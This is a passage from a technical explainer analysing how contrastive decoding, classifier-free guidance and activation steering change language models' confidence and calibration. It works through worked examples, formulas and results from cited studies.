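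If A is correct in 60% of such cases, the expert is calibrated and the mixture is overconfident by 17 percentage points. If the expert's three probabilities are exactly right, its expected log loss is 0.90 nats, equal to its entropy. The mixture's expected log loss is 0.97 nats, well above its entropy of 0.66.

If mixing never changes a calibrated expert's top token, accuracy stays the same, so any increase in average confidence is overconfidence. If mixing changes some top tokens, accuracy has to rise as much as average confidence for the two to match.

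This argument has a gap, because calibration only means that the expert is right in 60% of all the cases where its confidence is 0.6. It might be right in 77% of those where the amateur's distribution is as flat as in the table, and in a smaller share of those where the amateur is more confident. The mixture would then be better calibrated than the expert in cases like the one in the table. Defenders who treat contrastive decoding as a forecast of a larger model need something like this to be true. Testing it requires grouping predictions by the confidence of both models, since a reliability diagram for the expert alone averages over the amateur's confidence.

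### Comparison with temperature

A uniform amateur gives every token the same probability, which cancels in the normalisation. What remains is

p_β(x) ∝ p_expert(x)^(1 + β)

With a uniform amateur, the result is the expert at a temperature of 1/(1 + β). When β = 1, the temperature is 0.5, and the probabilities in the example become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. A uniform amateur contains no information about the text, so if the expert is calibrated, all of the added confidence is unjustified. Dividing the final logits by 1 + β removes it.

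The sharpening here comes entirely from the factor 1 + β on the expert's logits. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) introduced the original method, which scores each token by log p_expert − log p_amateur. With a uniform amateur, this ranks tokens by their expert probability. O'Brien and Lewis added the factor to separate the strength of the contrast from the scale of the logits, so that users could set the sampling temperature independently. This separation works if the two models' logits are about equally spread out. If the amateur's logits are less spread out, subtracting them removes less than the factor adds, and the result is sharper than the expert.

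Chang and colleagues use z_expert − (1/T)z_amateur, which does not have this factor. At T = 2, which corresponds to β = 1, it gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.58, 0.29 and 0.14, with an entropy of 0.95 nats, so the mixture is slightly less confident than the expert. Whether contrastive decoding produces overconfidence therefore depends partly on how the logits are scaled.

If the amateur's distribution is not uniform, a single temperature generally cannot undo the effect of mixing. In the example, mixing raises the odds of A against B from 2 to 4 and the odds of A against C from 6 to 18. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds, which restores the first to 2 but reduces the second to about 4.2 instead of 6.

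The problem is worse across contexts. Suppose the expert's probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in two contexts, and β = 1. In the first, the amateur's distribution is uniform, so mixing raises the top probability to 0.78. In the second, the amateur's probabilities match the expert's, so mixing changes nothing. A temperature of 2 restores the top probability to 0.60 in the first context but lowers it from 0.60 to 0.47 in the second.

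### Classifier-free guidance

Classifier-free guidance applies the same formula with one model in both roles. The expert is the model with the prompt and the amateur is the model without it, or with a "negative prompt" describing unwanted output. The method comes from image generation, and Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, adapted it to language models:

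P̂(w | c) ∝ P(w | c)^γ / P(w)^(γ − 1)

Here c is the prompt, w is the text that follows, and γ = 1 + β. Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary prompting. By Bayes' rule, the formula is equivalent to P(w) × P(c | w)^γ, so with γ = 1.5 the evidence from the prompt counts one and a half times.

Sanchez and colleagues ran Falcon-7b-Base on 32,902 examples from P3, a collection of tasks written as prompts. Guidance reduced mean entropy across generation steps from 5.4 to 4.7. It also shrank the smallest set of top tokens that together hold 90% of the probability, and these sets shared only about half their tokens with those from ordinary prompting. The top tokens mostly stayed near the top but changed order somewhat, which a temperature change cannot cause.

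The lower entropy was close to that of Falcon-7b-Instruct, the instruction-tuned version of the model, though the two methods favoured largely different tokens. Post-training often makes models overconfident, but similar entropy does not show that guidance makes them overconfident too. Sanchez and colleagues did not measure how often the tokens were right.

Their programming tests come closer to testing the probabilities. On HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, they gave CodeGen-350M up to 100 attempts at each problem, at a temperature of 0.2.

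| γ | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 11.0% | 22.0% |
| 1.1 | 11.8% | 20.1% |
| 1.5 | 10.9% | 18.3% |
| 2.0 | 8.6% | 17.6% |

A guidance strength of 1.1 slightly increased the number of problems solved on the first attempt but reduced the number solved within 100 attempts. Sanchez and colleagues found many problems that the model occasionally solved without guidance but never solved with it. Guidance had removed most of the probability from correct programs that were already unlikely. An overly sharp distribution would have this effect, although the sampling temperature of 0.2 had already sharpened the distribution considerably.

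*Less is More* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied guidance to Qwen3-8B on HumanEvalPlus, a harder version of HumanEval. The top token stayed the same in the vast majority of cases, mostly where entropy was low. It changed mainly at high-entropy positions, where the leading candidates are close in probability.

Yang and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1-7B by always taking the most likely token. Applying guidance only at uncertain positions raised its accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, from 29.3% to 51.5%. Changing the temperature could not have done this, because temperature doesn't change which token is most likely. Much of the gain came from avoiding the repetitive output that the unguided model often produced.

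### Whether accuracy keeps up

Reordering tokens can raise accuracy, which could justify some of the extra confidence. O'Brien and Lewis tested the effect of reordering on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with LLaMA-65B as the expert and a 1.5-billion-parameter model as the amateur. They always took the top token, so only the order of the tokens mattered. Accuracy rose from 51.0% with no contrast to 57.7% at β = 0.25 and 56.8% at β = 0.5, but fell to 44.6% at β = 1. If the amateur's distribution was flatter than the expert's, β = 1 would also have sharpened the resulting distribution the most, leaving the model more confident and less accurate than the expert alone.

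The effect also varies by task. In the same study, contrastive decoding lowered accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, from 72.2% to 69.9%. Sanchez and colleagues saw a similar split with LLaMA-7B at γ = 1.5. Accuracy rose from 73.6% to 81.3% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, but fell from 56.0% to 52.7% on TriviaQA.

Yang and colleagues compared guidance on every token with guidance only at uncertain positions, averaging eight runs on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems. The amateur was the same model with the words "OUTPUT ERROR" added, and the guidance strength was 1.5.

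| Model | No guidance | Every token | Best selective setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 54.2% | 48.3% | 62.9% |
| Ling-mini-2.0 | 60.0% | 65.0% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.8% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.3% | 75.4% | 81.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.6% | 72.9% | 84.6% |

Guiding every token lowered accuracy for four of the five models, though for Qwen3-8B the difference is one answer in 240. The last column is optimistic because it reports the best of five entropy thresholds, chosen using the test results themselves. For Qwen3-8B, Yang and colleagues also guided only the tokens with entropy of at most 1.5, and accuracy fell to 71.7%. They conclude that guiding tokens the model is confident about disrupts reasoning that was already sound.

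*From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) uses one formula, p_without^(1 − τ) × p_with^τ, to describe methods that contrast a model's next-token distributions with and without a supporting document. It argues that too much contrast disrupts generation when the two distributions already agree. If they were identical, the formula would return the same distribution for every τ, so the harm must come from small differences that a large τ magnifies. Values of τ between 0 and 1 interpolate between the two distributions and do not magnify their differences in this way.

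Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking by Subtraction*, intervene only where a model's confidence is lower than on recent tokens. Their amateur is the same model run on a copy of the reasoning in which neutral placeholders replace the high-confidence tokens. They measure confidence as the average negative log-probability of the top few tokens, which is higher when one token takes nearly all the probability and leaves little for the rest. With Qwen3-8B, this score rose from 6.355 to 6.673 at the low-confidence positions, and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 73.8% to 78.8%.

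Average confidence over whole solutions rose slightly for correct ones, from 18.89 to 18.98, and fell for incorrect ones, from 15.25 to 14.70, so the score separated right answers from wrong ones better. This counts against the idea that contrast inflates confidence everywhere. It isn't a calibration result, though, because the score is not a probability and there is no accuracy it should match.

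### When entropy rises

Subtracting the logits of an amateur model that is sharper than the expert can flatten the distribution. If the amateur's probabilities are proportional to the expert's raised to a power s, the mixture is proportional to p_expert^(1 + β(1 − s)). With s = 2 and β = 0.5, the exponent is 0.5, which flattens the expert's distribution. With s = 2 and β = 1, the exponent is zero and every token gets the same probability, while a larger β reverses the ranking of tokens.

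This can happen in real text. Li and colleagues observe that when both models give a repetitive token the highest probability, the expert's probability for it is often lower than the amateur's, so subtracting the amateur weakens the repetition. In their GPT-2 experiments, they ran the amateur at a temperature of 0.5, which sharpens its distribution and penalises its most probable tokens more heavily. Using the same temperature in the three-token example reduces the mixed probability of A from 0.77 to 0.73.

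Entropy can also rise and then fall as β increases. In the earlier "obvious blindness" example, the expert's logit for "Bees" is 1 higher than for "Invertebrates", and the amateur's is 4 higher. With only these two options, mixing gives "Bees" a logit lead of 1 − 3β. The two words tie at β = 1/3, where entropy peaks. At β = 1, the mixture gives "Invertebrates", the wrong answer, a probability of 0.88, which is higher than the 0.73 the expert gave "Bees".

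Tang and colleagues state that contrast sharpens a distribution only when the subtracted distribution has higher entropy, which is a useful rule of thumb but not always true. Suppose the expert gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the amateur gives them 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9. The amateur's entropy is 0.39 nats, well below the expert's 0.90. Mixing with β = 1 still reduces the entropy from 0.90 to 0.51, because it almost eliminates the third token. The covariance condition gives the correct answer here because it accounts for which tokens each model makes likely.

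The effect of guidance on entropy also depends on the starting point. Zhang and colleagues start from the model without a prompt (γ = 0) and find that guidance increases entropy when the prompted and unprompted logits have low covariance. For calibration, the relevant starting point is the prompted model (γ = 1), where low covariance makes entropy fall instead.

*How to Guide Your Language Flow* (2026) describes a case in which sharper amateurs work better. It reports training two continuous diffusion language models and guiding each with its own early checkpoints. The useful guides were the earliest checkpoints, which repeated phrases and had very low entropy. Generation collapsed with every checkpoint saved after entropy had climbed. The paper's hypothesis is that guidance pushes the model away from the low-entropy region. These models do not mix next-token logits, so the formula above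 does not apply to them directly.

### Sharpening an underconfident model

All the examples of overconfidence so far assume a calibrated expert. If the expert in the three-token example were right 77% of the time when its confidence was 0.6, mixing would correct its underconfidence almost exactly. Some models need sharpening, such as the underconfident base models in the step-by-step mathematics tests by Nakkiran and colleagues.

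Base models also had entropy well above their log loss on the long texts that Cao and colleagues studied. Reducing the temperature to between 0.95 and 0.8 brought entropy down towards the loss but increased the loss. Instruction tuning also lowered entropy and increased the loss, and it left the largest models with too little entropy. Sharpening can therefore make a model's average uncertainty match its average error while making its predictions of real text worse.

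They prove that this trade-off is avoidable in principle, with a correction that resembles contrastive decoding. It scores each candidate token y as

(1 + a) log p(y) − a × H_future(y)

where a is a fitted weight and H_future(y) is the expected entropy of the text that would follow y. Given accurate enough predictions of future entropy, the correction calibrates entropy without increasing the log loss. It is impractical to compute, and an amateur's log-probability is no substitute for future entropy, so the guarantee does not carry over to contrastive decoding.

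The case for sharpening is weaker for single tokens. *Conformal Nucleus Sampling* (2023) tested whether sets of OPT models' top tokens contained the actual next token as often as the models' probabilities implied. The models were overconfident at every level of entropy, most of all at the lowest, and larger models were slightly worse. Further sharpening would increase the error, particularly at the confident positions that the selective methods leave alone. Instruction-tuned models are usually overconfident already, so they have even less to gain.

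Sharper token distributions also affect confidence in final answers. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) argues that low-entropy decoding produces a narrow range of reasoning, so the model's answers agree with one another more often than they should. Sampling more varied reasoning and combining the answers reduces the effect. For underconfident base models, however, more agreement would help. Fitting a temperature to the expert alone could also increase agreement, so evidence that contrastive decoding helps has to show better calibration than the expert achieves at its best temperature.

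## The view that steering vectors pull a model away from a distribution it had learned

Contrastive decoding works on a model's outputs, so its effect on confidence follows from its formula. Activation steering changes activations partway through the network, so its effect on the probabilities depends on every later layer. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) simplifies the network enough to solve the problem exactly. In this simplified model, steering is also logit arithmetic, but it adds a fixed vector to the logits regardless of the prompt. If the model had already learned the right probabilities, steering can only make them less accurate.

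### A model simple enough to solve

The analysis covers the difference-of-means vector, the most common kind of steering vector. To build one for joy, a researcher runs a model on joyful texts and on other texts and records the activations at one layer. The vector v is the average activation for the joyful texts minus the average for the others.

The simplified model gives each context c its own activation h(c), which training can set freely. A matrix W maps the activation directly to logits, Wh(c). In the simplified training data, the vocabulary is divided into groups that stand for concepts, such as lowercase and uppercase letters, and each context contains tokens from only one group. A token has the same probability after every context from its own group and a single lower probability after all other contexts. For example, the letter "e" is more likely after "languag" than after "LANGUAG".

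Taimeskhanov and colleagues also assume perfect training, meaning that the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the data. The simplified model can come very close to this. On one dataset, it reached a loss of 1.3318, compared with a lowest possible loss of 1.3317.

Steering changes the logits from Wh to W(h + αv), which equals Wh + αWv. Because v is a difference between average activations and W is linear, Wv is a difference between average logits. Logits are log-probabilities plus a constant, so, apart from a constant that softmax removes, Wv gives each token x the value

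M(x) = (mean of log p(x | c) over positive contexts) − (mean of log p(x | c) over negative contexts)

This is the token's average log-odds between the two sets of contexts. After softmax, the steered probability is

p_α(x | c) = p(x | c) exp(αM(x)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one.

The result has the same form as DExperts with a weight of α. The expert is the average of the model's own log-probabilities after positive contexts, and the anti-expert is the same average after negative contexts. DExperts runs its two small models on the current text, so their ratio changes with the context, but M is fixed once the vector is built. The word "joyful" therefore gets the same multiplier after "The bride felt" as after "The square root of 49 is". Under Bayes' rule, the multiplier would depend on the evidence that "joyful" provides in the current context, so a fixed multiplier is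 an exact update only if that evidence is the same in every context.

### How token probabilities change with strength

A token gains probability while its M is above the average of M under the steered distribution, as with log ratios in contrastive decoding. That average rises with α at a rate equal to the variance of M, so a token with a middling M gains probability until the average exceeds its M, and then loses probability. Only tokens with the highest M keep rising, and only those with the lowest M fall throughout.

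In a made-up example, a joy vector acts on four possible next words.

| Word | M | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| joyful | 2 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| glad | 1 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| table | 0 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.003 |
| sad | −1 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.01 | under 0.001 |

The probability of "glad" peaks at about α = 1.3, even though the word fits the target concept. The probability of "table" peaks at about α = 0.08, where it is barely above its original 0.50.

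In the simplified model, M is positive for every token in the target concept and zero or negative for every other token. The probabilities of off-target tokens therefore peak at a lower α than those of target tokens. Some peak at a negative α, so positive steering only reduces them. The total probability of the target concept keeps rising along an S-shaped curve, even after some of its tokens start to become less likely.

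Taimeskhanov and colleagues infer that a middle range of steering strengths α is useful, where the model favours the concept but has not yet put nearly all its probability on a few tokens. The peaks also move with the context, which they take as a reason to adapt α to the prompt.

### The cost in cross-entropy

With perfect training, the average of M under the model equals its average in the data. The cross-entropy loss therefore has a slope of zero at α = 0, and for small α it increases by approximately

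(α²/2) × (average over contexts of the variance of M)

In the example, M has a variance of 0.65 under the original probabilities. The formula gives an increase of 0.08 nats at α = 0.5 and 0.32 nats at α = 1, while the exact increases are 0.09 and 0.38 nats. The approximation gets worse at larger α. The variance is zero only if every token has the same M, in which case steering does nothing. Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily degrades performance.

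The claim that this "necessarily" happens assumes perfect training. In general, the slope of the loss at α = 0 is the average of M under the model minus its average in real text. If a model used joyful words less often than real text does, a little steering towards joy would lower its loss. Instruction-tuned models may well have gaps like this, because preference training does not reward them for matching real text.

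The loss also measures how well the model predicts ordinary text, which may not be the kind of text the user wants. Even an exact Bayesian update to joyful text would raise the loss on ordinary text. The increase matters for calibration when the probabilities should still describe something steering has not changed, such as which answer to a medical question is correct.

### Miscalibration without lost information

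Suppose the original model is calibrated in a strong sense. Among all the contexts where it outputs a particular distribution p, the next tokens actually follow p. After steering, the simplified model gives all these contexts the same new distribution, p_α, but the next tokens still follow p. The average log loss rises by

KL(p ‖ p_α) = log Z − αE_p[M]

where E_p[M] is the average of M under p. This is the divergence of the steered probabilities from the true frequencies, and all of it is calibration error. Multiplying each steered probability by exp(−αM(x)) and renormalising recovers p exactly, so steering has not destroyed any information about which token comes next.

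Whether steering makes the model underconfident or overconfident depends on α. If the original probabilities in the example are right, "table" is correct 50% of the time and "joyful" 5%. At α = 1, "table" is still the most likely word, with a probability of 0.36, so the model is underconfident by 14 percentage points. At α = 2, the most likely word is "joyful", with a probability of 0.62, so the model is overconfident by 57 points.

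A fixed tilt cannot add information, unlike a second model's logits, which depend on the current text. Applying a fixed tilt to a calibrated model can only increase the loss.

### What the simplified model leaves out

In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, the steered vector usually passes through several more layers. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write the final logits as

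W × LN(h + αv + R(α))

R(α) is everything the later layers add, and it depends on both the prompt and the steering. LN is a normalisation step that rescales the activation to a roughly fixed length. The simplified model omits both, so its readout from activation to logits is linear. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also acknowledge that real contexts mix concepts and that abstract concepts rarely correspond to fixed sets of tokens.

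Normalisation makes the loss level off at high steering strengths. In the simplified model, all the probability eventually goes to the tokens with the highest M, and the loss keeps growing. In a transformer, each later layer normalises its input, so R(α) stays bounded while αv keeps growing. The logits approach W × LN(v), which does not depend on the prompt, so the model gives the same next-token distribution after every text and its loss stops growing.

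Recalibration cannot undo that, because the output no longer contains any information about the prompt. The best possible correction would assign each token its overall frequency in text. This would be calibrated but unhelpful, like always predicting the base rate.

### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen3-8B. They built vectors for twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying, mathematics and medicine. Gemma 3 12B wrote 500 texts expressing each concept. In the main experiments, the negative set was 500 texts the model being tested wrote from an empty prompt.

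For each model and concept, they tracked eight of the most likely tokens at α = 200. Most of these tokens rose and then fell in probability, while a few kept rising. At middle and late layers, the tokens usually suited the concept, such as "horrifying" and "murderous" for evil. Tokens at early layers suited it less well. Because they chose tokens that were likely at α = 200, these plots test the rise and fall better than they test the claim that off-target tokens peak first.

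In a more direct test of the formula, the tokens with the most extreme M dominated at high strengths, as predicted, when the team steered the final layer, but generally did not when it steered intermediate layers. This fits the theory's limits, since steering at a later layer leaves fewer layers to disturb the linear readout. It also means that the formula is least accurate in the middle of the network, where people usually steer.

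The team measured how often a concept appeared in generated text by sampling 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every steering strength and having Gemma 3 12B judge them. Most of the curves of frequency against strength were S-shaped, as predicted. In some of the exceptions, punctuation became the most likely next token and the output broke down. For evil in Gemma 3 1B, part of the irregularity arose because the judge counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil.

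They measured cross-entropy on a million tokens of FineWeb, a large collection of web text. In every model, the loss formed a U around α = 0 and levelled off at high strengths. Steering towards evil also lowered MMLU accuracy as α increased. The U shape is only weak support for the formula, because any smooth curve is approximately quadratic near its minimum, and the tests did not check whether the curvature equals the average variance of M. The minimum's position near α = 0 is more informative, because it suggests that the models had little to gain from small amounts of steering.

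### One strength, unequal shifts

The simplified model predicts that a given steering strength shifts the log-odds between two tokens by the same amount in every context. There is good evidence that the shift is constant on average, but more of it concerns concepts than tokens.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would say various statements typical of a persona, such as a psychopath. They varied the steering strength m and the number N of example answers in the prompt, up to 128. Their formula for the log-odds of giving the persona's answer is

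am + b + γN^(1 − k)

where a, b, γ and k are fitted numbers. They interpret steering as a change in the model's prior belief in the persona, and the examples as evidence. On strengths held out of the fit, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's average probabilities, across five personas.

Adding a constant to an answer's log-odds affects calibration because it changes the probability without any new evidence about the answer. If a model gives a yes/no answer a calibrated probability of 0.7, adding 1 to the log-odds raises this to 0.86. The same shift raises 0.5 to 0.73 and 0.95 to 0.98.

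However, steering towards a persona differs from adding a fixed amount to each token's logit. The persona's answer was "Yes" for half of the statements and "No" for the rest, so raising the logit of "Yes" everywhere would have helped on one half and hurt on the other. The later layers must therefore convert a general shift towards the persona into the persona's answer to each statement, which a linear readout cannot do.

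The constant shift held only for steering strengths up to 3 in either direction for three personas, and up to 1.5 for the other two. Steering typically worked in only one or a few layers, and had no clear effect on some models, including phi-4-mini-instruct. Bigelow and colleagues also found that their formula fits averages better than it fits individual answers.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, studied 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions with Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. For each question, they measured how quickly the logit of the intended answer rose relative to that of the other answer as α increased. This slope varied widely from question to question within every dataset. In several datasets, steering moved almost half of the answers in the wrong direction.

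The fixed tilt may be part of the explanation. The intended answer was A on some questions and B on others, so a vector that only favoured A would fail on about half of them. Tan and colleagues balanced the letters when they built the vectors, yet models were still easier to steer towards one letter, or towards "Yes" or "No". These biases explained much of the variation in some datasets and little in others. Correcting the model's ordinary preference for a letter would not remove these biases, because they are in how strongly the model responds to steering.

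Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that steering moved about a third of Llama 2 7B Chat's answers the wrong way across 36 similar datasets, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% by dataset. They built vectors from seven kinds of prompt, and none was clearly better than the rest. Steering was more reliable when the differences between positive and negative activations pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups of activations were well separated along the vector. Braun (2025) argues in a thesis on the same experiments, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, that a single fixed vector is too simple for many behaviours.

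A vector that separates examples of a concept well can still suppress that concept when added. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) steered individual attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. They found such vectors for all 15 combinations of three models and five concepts. One vector for wealth-seeking in Qwen 2.5 14B ranked a positive example above a negative one 97% of the time, yet adding more of it steadily made the model less wealth-seeking. This is impossible in the simplified model, where the target concept's tokens always have a positive M.

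Torop and colleagues found that the inverted vectors made later attention heads respond as if the concept were absent. Using this response to decide which vectors to reverse improved a standard steering method in 27 of 30 experiments, by between 0.9% and 138%. An inverted vector is relatively easy to fix because its average effect is consistently backwards. Reversal does not help when the vector makes the intended answer more likely on some questions and less likely on others.

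### Sharp directions

*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi et al., 2026) gives an explanation for this unevenness. Adding a small steering vector αv changes the logits by about αJ(x)v, where the matrix J(x) describes how the logits respond to small changes in the activation on prompt x. J is always W in the simplified model, but in a transformer it varies with the prompt, so the same vector can have different effects on different prompts.

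They measure how strongly the model responds in each direction using the steering Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on a target token with respect to the steering vector. The main part of it is

α² × (average over prompts of Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J)

where p is the steered next-token distribution. For a single prompt, the curvature that this gives along v, divided by α², is the variance of the logit changes Jv under p. With a linear readout, this becomes the variance of M. The main part of the Hessian is therefore a more general version of the quantity that controls the loss in the simplified model.

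Azizi and colleagues call the directions with the most curvature "sharp" and argue that responses along them vary erratically between prompts. The algebra shows only that the responses are large, so experiments are needed to determine whether they also change direction.

They ran those experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with four behaviours and three layers per model, for a total of 36 conditions. The estimated curvature in the sharpest direction was 50 to 3,727 times that in the flattest. These ratios are rough, since in one check the ratio rose from 766 to 1,488 when the estimation ran longer. The 15 sharpest directions contained only 1–5% of each steering vector's squared length. When they kept only that part and rescaled it to full length, it favoured the wrong token on 53–100% of inputs, depending on the condition.

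The paper describes this as a reversal of behaviour in all 36 conditions, but the lower figures are weaker evidence, because vectors made in the same way from random directions also favoured the wrong token on 60–86% of inputs in most conditions. The measure compares the two tokens after steering, so it can also count inputs where the model already preferred the wrong one. The evidence is stronger at the extremes. On refusal of harmful requests, the sharp part failed on every input at all three Llama layers. At the best layer for each pair of model and behaviour, vectors made from the flattest directions had the lowest failure rate in 11 of the 12 pairs.

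The sharp part also affects how far the model moves from its original distribution. At α = 3 on Llama, the full steering vector produced a KL divergence of about 19 nats per token during generation. At that divergence, a token drawn from one distribution typically has about 180 million times less probability under the other. Removing the sharp part cut the divergence by a factor of three to four, to about five or six nats. The sharp part alone also produced about 19 nats, but this is weaker evidence because rescaling had made it about six times as long as in the original vector.

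Removing the sharp part also helped more than reversing the vector. At layer 10 of Qwen, a vector meant to strengthen refusal of harmful requests instead lowered the refusal rate from 78% to 44%. Reversing the vector gave a rate of 68%, and removing its sharp part gave 98%. Removing the sharp part improved on the standard vector in all 25 conditions the team tested with generated text.

Steering can also lose information when it shifts answers by unequal amounts. Suppose it adds 1 to the log-odds of some answers and subtracts 1 from others, and the output doesn't indicate which shift was applied. A steered probability of 0.7 could then come from an original probability of 0.46 or 0.86. If the original model was calibrated and both cases are equally common, answers at 0.7 are right 66% of the time. The calibration error is only four percentage points, but the steered probabilities no longer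 separate answers that are right 46% of the time from answers that are right 86% of the time.

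## The view that calibration can be kept or restored by design

Much of the damage in these examples comes from the design of the intervention. Taimeskhanov and colleagues note that people usually tune the steering strength ad hoc. More careful methods limit how far the probabilities can move, or avoid disturbing what the intervention is not meant to change. These methods are designed for fidelity. Recalibration, which uses known answers to correct the probabilities afterwards, is the only approach here designed to improve calibration directly.

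### Capping the shift

A simple rule is to use the largest strength that keeps the steered probabilities close to the original ones. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Procedural Memory*, applied this rule to agents, which are models that act in an environment such as a simulated online shop. They tried a fixed list of strengths and kept the largest that satisfied

KL(p ‖ p_α) ≤ ε

where p and p_α are the next-token distributions before and after steering, and ε is the cap. For a model whose probabilities were right, this divergence is the rise in log loss from steering, so the cap limits the harm.

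With Qwen3-8B, the average score across four environments rose from 30.6 to 36.3, while a standard difference-of-means vector lowered it to 22.8. Zhao and colleagues also built a new vector for each task from similar past tasks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the cap. Testing the strengths took 130 milliseconds, almost twice as long as processing the prompt.

Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025), in *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, steered reasoning models to write shorter solutions. They built a steering vector from the difference between activations on concise and verbose solutions, and derived a formula for how strongly to apply it.

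Their bound uses J, the same matrix of logit responses as in the analysis of sharp directions. Let a be the length of Jv, the logit change per unit of strength. J itself changes as the activation moves, and L limits how quickly. The total logit change is then αJv plus a remainder of length at most Lα²/2. The KL divergence is never more than a quarter of the squared length of the logit change, which gives

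KL(p ‖ p_α) ≤ ¼(aα + ½Lα²)² = ¼a²α² + ¼aLα³ + (1/16)L²α⁴

They set the cap at 0.001 nats and solve for α without the last term, then reduce the answer slightly to compensate. If L is zero, the result is α = 2√0.001/a. The cap is strict, since by Pinsker's inequality no token's probability can change by more than √(0.001/2), or 2.2 percentage points.

In practice the divergence could exceed the cap. The formula uses the median value of a from 50 examples, so about half of all contexts may respond more strongly than it assumes. The derivation also covers a change to only one activation, but the method steers every generated token. Later layers therefore also draw on the steered activations of earlier tokens.

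On the MATH500 mathematics problems, steering shortened DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's average solution from 3,984 tokens to 1,543, while accuracy went from 88.8% to 89.0%. Across a range of steering strengths, accuracy began to drop near the value of α that the formula had chosen. The formula therefore seems useful for setting α, but these tests did not measure calibration.

### Charging for the shift

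A cap decides how far to move along a given vector. Entesari and colleagues instead choose the vector itself, weighing reward against the cost in KL divergence. The exact cost is hard to optimise, because steering one token also changes the text that follows and therefore the cost of later tokens. They replace it with a quadratic approximation for each token:

KL(p_u ‖ p) ≈ ½uᵀFu, where F = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W

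Here u is the steering vector, p_u is the steered distribution, W is the matrix that maps activations to logits, and F is the Fisher information matrix. The right-hand side equals half the variance of the logit changes Wu under the original probabilities, the same quantity that determined the harm from steering in the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues. Two vectors of equal length can therefore do very different amounts of harm.

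The approximation holds only for small changes, and it can be too low or too high. For the joy vector in the earlier four-word example, it gives 1.30 nats at α = 2, where the exact divergence is 1.50, and 5.18 nats at α = 4, where the exact divergence is 2.71.

Entesari and colleagues compared penalties on 100 prompts with LFM2.5-1.2B, a small instruction-tuned model. A separate model scored the responses. The table gives the best score found for each prompt and the final KL divergence, summed over the tokens of the original model's responses.

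| Method | Best reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic penalty | 9.60 | 47.5 |
| No penalty | 9.31 | 162.2 |
| Direct KL penalty | 8.49 | 120.1 |
| Penalty on vector length | 8.39 | 0.9 |
| Best of 256 unsteered responses | 8.89 | – |

The quadratic penalty gave the highest reward and cut the divergence by 71% compared with no penalty. Penalising the vector's length kept the model much closer to the original but gave a lower reward than picking the best of 256 unsteered responses. The direct KL penalty did worse than its approximation on both measures, and Entesari and colleagues do not identify the cause. They caution that the results describe these settings and not the best possible trade-off.

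Even the best-performing method changes the probabilities substantially. Responses had at most 512 tokens, so its total of 47.5 nats averages at least 0.09 nats per token, about 90 times the cap that Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram used.

Other work applies the same geometry. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, reports that across architectures, how unevenly a model responds to different directions predicts the size of an intervention's side effects. *SteerCheck* (2026) describes a way to compare steering vectors fairly. Because vectors of equal length can affect the output by different amounts, it scales each one until its average KL divergence on neutral prompts is between 0.09 and 0.11.

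### Sparing what is not the target

The total KL divergence between the distributions before and after steering includes the change the user wanted. *FishBack* (2026) isolates the off-target change by dropping the target concept's tokens from both distributions, renormalising what remains, and measuring the KL divergence between the results. In the joy example, removing "joyful" and "glad" leaves "table" and "sad" with probabilities of 0.625 and 0.375. Steering at α = 1 changes these to 0.82 and 0.18, an off-target divergence of 0.10 nats.

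This measure doesn't count how much probability moves to the concept as a whole. The probability of "table" could fall from 0.50 to 0.05 with no off-target divergence, as long as the probability of "sad" fell by the same factor. If "table" was correct half the time, the model would be badly miscalibrated.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, try to protect unrelated features inside the model. They treat a feature as a direction f in activation space and define collateral damage as the average squared change along the features that steering is not meant to affect. If steering moves the activation from h to x, the damage is

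(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

where Σ is the average of ffᵀ. Nobody can list all of a model's features, so they estimate Σ from the average of hhᵀ over activations on ordinary text. Their method, COAST, keeps the activation's length fixed, requires a chosen degree of alignment with the target direction, and searches for the x that does the least damage. If every direction were equally costly, the answer would be a plain rotation towards the target, a method known as Slerp.

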